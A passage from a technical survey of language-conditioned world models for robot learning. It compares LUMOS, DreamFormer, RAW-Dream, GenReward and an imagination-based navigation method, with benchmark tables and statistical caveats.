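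Until recently, models trained without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer in more complicated games such as Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) closed this gap by training the model to predict its own continuous internal representation. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) similarly uses a transformer to predict the encoder's output for the next image. Its model improved results on navigation tasks that require long-term memory and matched strong methods on robot control.

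All three are reinforcement learning agents that train with task rewards, and those rewards can teach the world model which details matter. It is not known whether their latent states would be as good after training on reward-free data. Removing GenRL's decoder would also have a downside, because GenRL computes its reward with the decoder's first layer and uses the whole decoder to show users what a prompt means. FOUNDER would be easier to rebuild without a decoder, since it needs one only to train the world model.

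The planner by Li and colleagues is the closest existing combination of language with a reconstruction-free world model. It predicts the internal vectors of a video-language model, whereas they describe GenRL as adding a learned adapter to a reconstruction-based world model. After training on large sets of real and simulated robot recordings, their system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks on a real arm with new objects and instructions.

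It doesn't train a policy, though, and separate software handles the hardest physical part of those tasks. That software proposes ways to grasp each object and plans the motion, and the world model only ranks the proposals. When the planner had to search for its own pushing movements, it moved the correct cube at least 3 cm without disturbing the others in 51% of attempts.

The system also needs the camera's exact position and a geometric model of the robot, because it draws each proposed movement as a series of images before predicting the outcome. When Li's team replaced these images with the raw numbers that describe an action, the success rate in their simulated test fell from 87% to 24%. GenRL and FOUNDER work directly from such numbers.

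None of these newer systems turns a prompt into a latent target and then trains a policy in imagination to reach it without labelled rewards. No published work appears to have combined GenRL's or FOUNDER's method of translating prompts into latent targets with a world model like Dreamer 4. *DreamFormer* (2026) trains a language-conditioned policy inside a transformer world model, but it relies on some recordings paired with written instructions.

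Connecting a prompt to Dreamer 4 would take more than swapping the world model. Its Minecraft version represents each frame with 256 vectors, so a connector would have to produce 2,048 vectors for eight frames from a single embedding of 768 numbers, filling in far more detail than GenRL's connector does. FOUNDER's approach depends on a state that summarises the recent past, but Dreamer 4 has no such compact memory. Its transformer looks back over the last 192 frames instead, so a goal that includes speed or direction might have to be a short sequence again.

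## Variants that use demonstrations, instructions or pretrained robot policies

GenRL and FOUNDER train a separate policy for every prompt, which takes hours, and both teams tested only in simulation. Several related methods follow a new instruction immediately or work on a physical robot arm, but they rely on inputs that GenRL and FOUNDER don't need, such as written instructions for some of the recordings, demonstrations of the task, or a policy that can already control an arm.

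### LUMOS

*LUMOS* (Nematollahi, DeMoss and colleagues, 2025) teaches a robot arm from play data. A person records this data by steering the arm remotely and doing whatever comes to mind with the objects in reach. *LUMOS* first trains a world model on all the recordings, without any language. It then trains a single policy inside the world model. The policy takes the instruction as an input, so it needs no further training for a new instruction.

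Each training example is a short stretch of recording. The world model encodes the stretch as latent states $s^E_t$, and the policy starts in imagination from the first of them. Its goal is a written instruction if the stretch has one, and otherwise the last latent state of the stretch. At each step, the reward compares the imagined state $s^\pi_t$ with the recorded one:

$$r_t = \frac{s^E_t \cdot s^\pi_t}{\max(\|s^E_t\|, \|s^\pi_t\|)^2} = \cos(s^E_t, s^\pi_t)\;\frac{\min(\|s^E_t\|, \|s^\pi_t\|)}{\max(\|s^E_t\|, \|s^\pi_t\|)}$$

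The right-hand side is the cosine similarity, as in GenRL, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter vector's length to the longer one's. Two states that point the same way but differ in length by a factor of two give a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and only identical states give the full reward. The formula comes from DITTO, an earlier imitation method, where it worked better than plain cosine similarity.

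GenRL generates its target from the prompt, and that target can be vague or impossible to reach. LUMOS's target is a recording of the same arm, so the arm can perform the recorded motion. The target also begins in the same state as the rollout, so LUMOS doesn't need GenRL's search for the best alignment.

LUMOS has to learn what instructions mean from its own labelled recordings. It uses a small pretrained sentence encoder and no video-language model. A contrastive loss like CLIP's pulls the features of each instruction towards those of the latent states it describes. An instruction very different from those the annotators wrote is therefore unlikely to work, whereas GenRL can use what InternVideo2 learned from millions of captioned clips.

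The researchers say the labels cover less than 1% of the data, which understates the labelling work. For their real robot, annotators described about 2,800 randomly chosen stretches of a three-hour recording, or about one for every four seconds. The percentage is presumably a share of all the overlapping stretches that could be cut from the recording.

#### Results on CALVIN

CALVIN is a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and coloured blocks. The benchmark gives the arm 1,000 chains of five instructions, and a chain ends at the first failure. Nematollahi's team report the average number of instructions completed:

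| Method | Completed out of five |
|---|---|
| MCIL | 1.48 |
| HULC | 2.27 |
| LUMOS | 2.34 |
| LUMOS, copying recorded actions instead of maximising the reward | 1.68 |
| LUMOS without a latent plan | 1.81 |
| LUMOS without the contrastive loss | 2.05 |

MCIL and HULC use behaviour cloning, so they learn to copy the recorded actions and have no world model. LUMOS's lead of 0.07 over HULC is weak evidence that it performs better, since each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 over three training runs. The team also trained every method on 64 × 64 images to limit the computation the world model needs. HULC scores 2.64 with its usual, larger images.

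The ablation is better evidence for learning in imagination. When the researchers replaced the latent reward with behaviour cloning, LUMOS's score fell from 2.34 to 1.68. A policy that only copies never trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, so small errors add up over a long chain. When the policy drifts from the recording in imagination, it earns more reward by returning to it.

The latent plan is there because an arm can often get from the same start to the same goal in several ways, for instance by pushing a block or by lifting it. During training, one network compresses the whole recorded stretch into a plan and passes it to the policy, while another learns to predict that plan from the start and the goal alone. At test time, only the second network supplies the plan. Removing the plans lowered the share of chains in which the arm completed the first instruction from 80.7%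 to 76.5%, and the share in which it completed all five from 21.1% to 11.0%.

#### Results on a real arm

The same team then trained LUMOS on three hours of play data from a real Franka arm in a scene with a stove, cabinet, bowl, pan, carrot and eggplant. The policy learned entirely inside the world model and was transferred directly to the robot. It succeeded in 67.7% of attempts on average, compared with 63.4% for HULC. With about 440 attempts per method, the standard error of this 4.3-point gap is about 3 points, so the two methods again performed about equally. In 20 chains of five instructions, LUMOS completed an average of 2.05 instructions per chain and HULC 1.90.

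LUMOS's policy succeeded in 75.9% of attempts in the world model, which overestimated its success rate on the real robot by about eight percentage points. The gap was much larger on some tasks, such as lifting the pan out of the cabinet, which worked in 60% of simulated attempts and 35% of real ones. Nematollahi and colleagues call this a general weakness of the approach, because it is hard to know in advance whether a world model is good enough to train a useful policy.

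### DreamFormer

*DreamFormer* keeps LUMOS's reward and policy training but changes the world model. It uses full-resolution images from two cameras, since a small block on a desk is hard to make out at 64 × 64 pixels. A larger encoder compresses these images into 64 categorical variables, twice as many as in LUMOS, and a Transformer predicts the next state.

Each time step is a single token in the Transformer's sequence. Other Transformer world models use 16 or 196 tokens per image. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a rollout with 16 tokens per step needs about $16^2 = 256$ times as many comparisons as one with a single token per step.

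CALVIN has four versions of the desk, with different colours and layouts, which makes it possible to test a policy on a desk that it has never seen:

| | Trained and tested on one desk | Trained on four desks, tested on one of them | Trained on three desks, tested on the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMOS | 2.34 | – | – |
| DreamFormer | 2.52 | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| HULC | 2.64 | 3.06 | 0.67 |
| GR-1 | – | 4.21 | 3.06 |

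DreamFormer's lead over LUMOS is moderate, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over three runs. The new encoder, which the paper directly credits for the lead, is not enough by itself. DreamFormer's world model also trains on randomly shifted images, and without the shifts the score was 2.15, below LUMOS. HULC is still ahead on a single desk. It gains much of its accuracy by controlling the arm from the viewpoint of the gripper's camera, and a version without this scored 2.24.

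DreamFormer's strongest result is on the unseen desk, where its score is nearly double HULC's. This supports the paper's argument that knowledge of how objects move transfers better than copied actions. LUMOS has no published score in this setting, so the test doesn't show how much the Transformer contributes.

Pretraining on outside video helps much more than either. GR-1 is a behaviour-cloning policy that first learned to predict frames in a large video collection. It scored 3.06 on the unseen desk, although it used only the labelled part of the robot data. If the only goal is to make an arm follow instructions, GR-1 is currently a better choice than a world model trained on CALVIN alone.

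DreamFormer does confirm the most interesting result from LUMOS. With a different world model, replacing the latent reward with behaviour cloning lowered the score from 2.44 to 1.70, almost the same drop as before. (The reference score is 2.44 because the ablation used smaller image shifts.)

### RAW-Dream: improving a pretrained robot policy

Yucen Wang and Rui Yu, two of FOUNDER's developers, also led its most direct successor, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites GenRL and FOUNDER for the idea of training a world model on broad data with no particular task in mind. Its method, RAW-Dream, keeps that idea but drops the latent target. Instead, it uses a vision-language model to classify videos of the robot's imagined attempts as successes or failures.

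The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs motor commands. It has already learned from thousands of robot demonstrations, but such policies often fail on new tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, ten fine-tuned VLAs averaged only 22% on tasks with unfamiliar instructions and pictures.

RAW-Dream adapts a VLA to new tasks as follows:

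1. **World model.** The researchers take a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and train it to predict what the camera will show after given robot actions. They then freeze it.
2. **Demonstrations.** The policy trains briefly on one to three demonstrations of each new task.
3. **Imagined attempts.** From the same starting image, the policy makes eight attempts inside the world model.
4. **Reward.** Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, receives each video with the instruction and classifies it five times. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if at least four answers are "success", and 0 otherwise.
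5. **Update.** The policy shifts towards the attempts that did better than the rest of the group.

The last step uses the advantage $\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$, where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so RAW-Dream discards the group.

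This explains why RAW-Dream needs demonstrations. Without any, the policy succeeded on only 3.7% of the new tasks. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail about 74% of the time. With one demonstration per task, the success rate rose to 43.4%, and all eight would fail only about 1% of the time. GenRL and FOUNDER can start with an untrained policy because their rewards vary at every step, even between two bad attempts.

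#### Results in simulation

For the simulated tests, Wang and colleagues trained the world model on data from 90 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark and evaluated the policy on 40 others, in four groups. The table shows success rates in per cent. The second column counts the demonstrations and recorded attempts that each method used from the group being tested:

| | Task data | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
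|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 10 | 54.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 20.2 | 43.4 |
| RAW-Dream | 10 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| RAW-Dream, world model also trained on the demonstrations | 10 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 36.6 | 57.1 |
| RAW-Dream, world model also trained on 500 attempts | 510 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator, short | 522 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 | 47.9 |
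| Reinforcement learning in the simulator, long | 2,570 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 65.2 | 22.4 | 58.8 |

RAW-Dream improved the average by 8.9 points with no data from the new tasks beyond the demonstrations, but it gained almost nothing on the Object tasks. These tasks involve objects that the world model had never seen, and its predicted videos were by far the worst on them. GenRL's arm failed to open the unfamiliar cabinet for much the same reason. Adding the ten demonstrations to the world model's training data raised the Object score from 47.2% to 60.2%.

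RAW-Dream beat reinforcement learning that used 50 times as much real data, a result the paper stresses. However, that short run in the simulator made only one policy update, whereas RAW-Dream usually made 50. The long run is a fairer comparison, and it beat the version of RAW-Dream with the frozen world model.

The world model's data in this experiment is also only loosely task-free, because the researchers collected it by adding noise to the actions of a policy that had learned all 90 tasks from expert demonstrations. GenRL's recordings have the same limitation.

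#### Guarding against false successes

Unlike GenRL and FOUNDER, RAW-Dream checks for unrealistic predictions. Its video generator starts from random noise, so when Qwen3-VL judges an attempt successful, the method replays the same actions with new noise and has Qwen3-VL judge the new video. If that video shows a failure, the first success was probably a prediction error, and the attempt no longer affects the policy.

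The check raised the score in all eight comparisons, by an average of nearly three points, with the largest gains on the Long tasks. It made the simulation step about 1.3 times slower, and it can only catch errors that change with the noise. For example, if the world model always wrongly predicts that a loose grip holds, both videos will show success.

Qwen3-VL is another source of error. On the Goal tasks, only 61% of the attempts it accepted were real successes, and it accepted only about a quarter of the real successes. The policy still improved by 8 points on these tasks. A dedicated classifier trained on the ten demonstrations worked much worse. With it, the policy's average score fell to 31.7%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

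#### Results on a real arm

On a real arm, the world model learned from public robot recordings and about four hours of play. The policy received three demonstrations per task. Practice in imagination then raised its successes from 60 to 86 out of 120 attempts:

| | Stack block | Place pot | Put spoon in bowl | Place cup in pot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations | 12/30 | 22/30 | 11/30 | 15/30 | 50.0% |
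| After practice in imagination | 15/30 | 27/30 | 20/30 | 24/30 | 71.7% |

The overall gain is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gain on stacking blocks alone could be. This is stronger evidence than LUMOS's narrow lead over HULC that practice in a world model can improve a physical robot. The reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation, taking about two days on eight H200 graphics cards.

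A frozen world model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes and reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), *World-VLA-Loop* addresses this by training the world model further on the updated policy's attempts. This gives up RAW-Dream's main advantage, a simulator that needs no further preparation for each task.

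### Generated videos as an additional reward

GenReward is closer to GenRL in one respect, because it turns the instruction into a video of the goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tune a large video generator on recordings of robots and use it to produce that video. The reward has three parts:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{video}} + \beta\, r_{\text{frame}} + r_{\text{env}}$$

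The term $r_{\text{video}}$ is the cosine similarity between the generated video and the agent's recent images. The term $r_{\text{frame}}$ estimates how likely the agent is to reach the frame that best fits the instruction, and $r_{\text{env}}$ is the environment's task reward.

With these additions, a DreamerV3 agent's return rose from 398 to 822 on a bin-picking task and from 154 to 814 on placing an object on a shelf. The generated videos clearly help, but these experiments don't show that they could replace the task reward. GenReward therefore suits someone who already has a reward function that works poorly. The agent also keeps acting in the real environment while it learns.

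### Navigation from one image and an instruction

*Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies LUMOS's reward to mobile robots. The robot receives one camera image and an instruction such as "turn left at the first corner", and must output its whole route without seeing any more images. The dataset contains 39,016 recorded routes, each with three instructions. A language model wrote most of the instructions from human examples, and people checked them.

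The researchers compared two designs. In the imagination method, a world model with about a billion parameters predicts what the robot will see, and an actor and critic train on its latent states. The reward again measures how closely the imagined states follow the recorded ones. The alternative is a single pretrained model with seven billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to output the next action and the next image together. A route counts as a success if it ends within one average step of the recorded destination:

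| | Imagination method | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar environments | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Success, unfamiliar environments | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Success, mixed test set | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Position error, familiar environments | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Position error, unfamiliar environments | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| Seconds per step | 6.4 | 20.5 |

The single model and the imagination method perform equally well in familiar environments, where the imagination method is three times faster. The single model is clearly better in off-road driving, which was unfamiliar because most of the training data came from buildings and pavements. Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to its pretraining and partly to learning prediction and action together. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the imagination method's world model was smaller and did not start from a pretrained model.

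Success depends heavily on the quality of the world model. When the team trained the same actor and critic inside an earlier navigation world model that also received the instructions, success in familiar environments was only 0.29.

Unlike the other world models in this section, this one receives the instruction as an input to its predictions. Removing this input lowered success in familiar environments from 0.43 to 0.35. In this task, the instruction contains information about the surroundings. For example, "pass the glass-walled office" describes what lies beyond the first image. However, a model given the destination may predict arrival even when the actions lead elsewhere. To avoid this, Hafner and colleagues prevent the task input from directly influencing Dreamer 4's predictions.

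All the scores come from comparing predicted routes with recorded ones, so they don't show whether a robot that receives new images on the way could correct its mistakes. Training in imagination helped LUMOS most with this kind of correction.

### What each method needs

| Method | Instructions or captions | Demonstrations or play | Task reward | Training for a new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
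| GenRL, FOUNDER | None | None required | None for the new task | Hours on one graphics card |
| LUMOS, DreamFormer | About one per four seconds of play | Hours of play | None | None |
| RAW-Dream | A description of each task | One to three demonstrations per task, plus robot data for pretraining | None | About two days on eight cards for a group of tasks |
| GenReward | A description of each task | Robot videos to fine-tune the generator | Yes | Training in the real environment |
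| Imagined navigation | Three per route | 28,813 recorded routes for training | None | None |

Agents trained with true task rewards collected much of GenRL's and FOUNDER's data, so the first row, which looks the least demanding, still depends on rewards. Play data could remove that dependence, and a few hours of it were enough for both real robot arms.

GenRL and FOUNDER could learn from the same recordings without the instructions, but neither team has tried this. Doing so would directly test whether a pretrained video-language model can replace the thousands of descriptions that LUMOS's annotators wrote.
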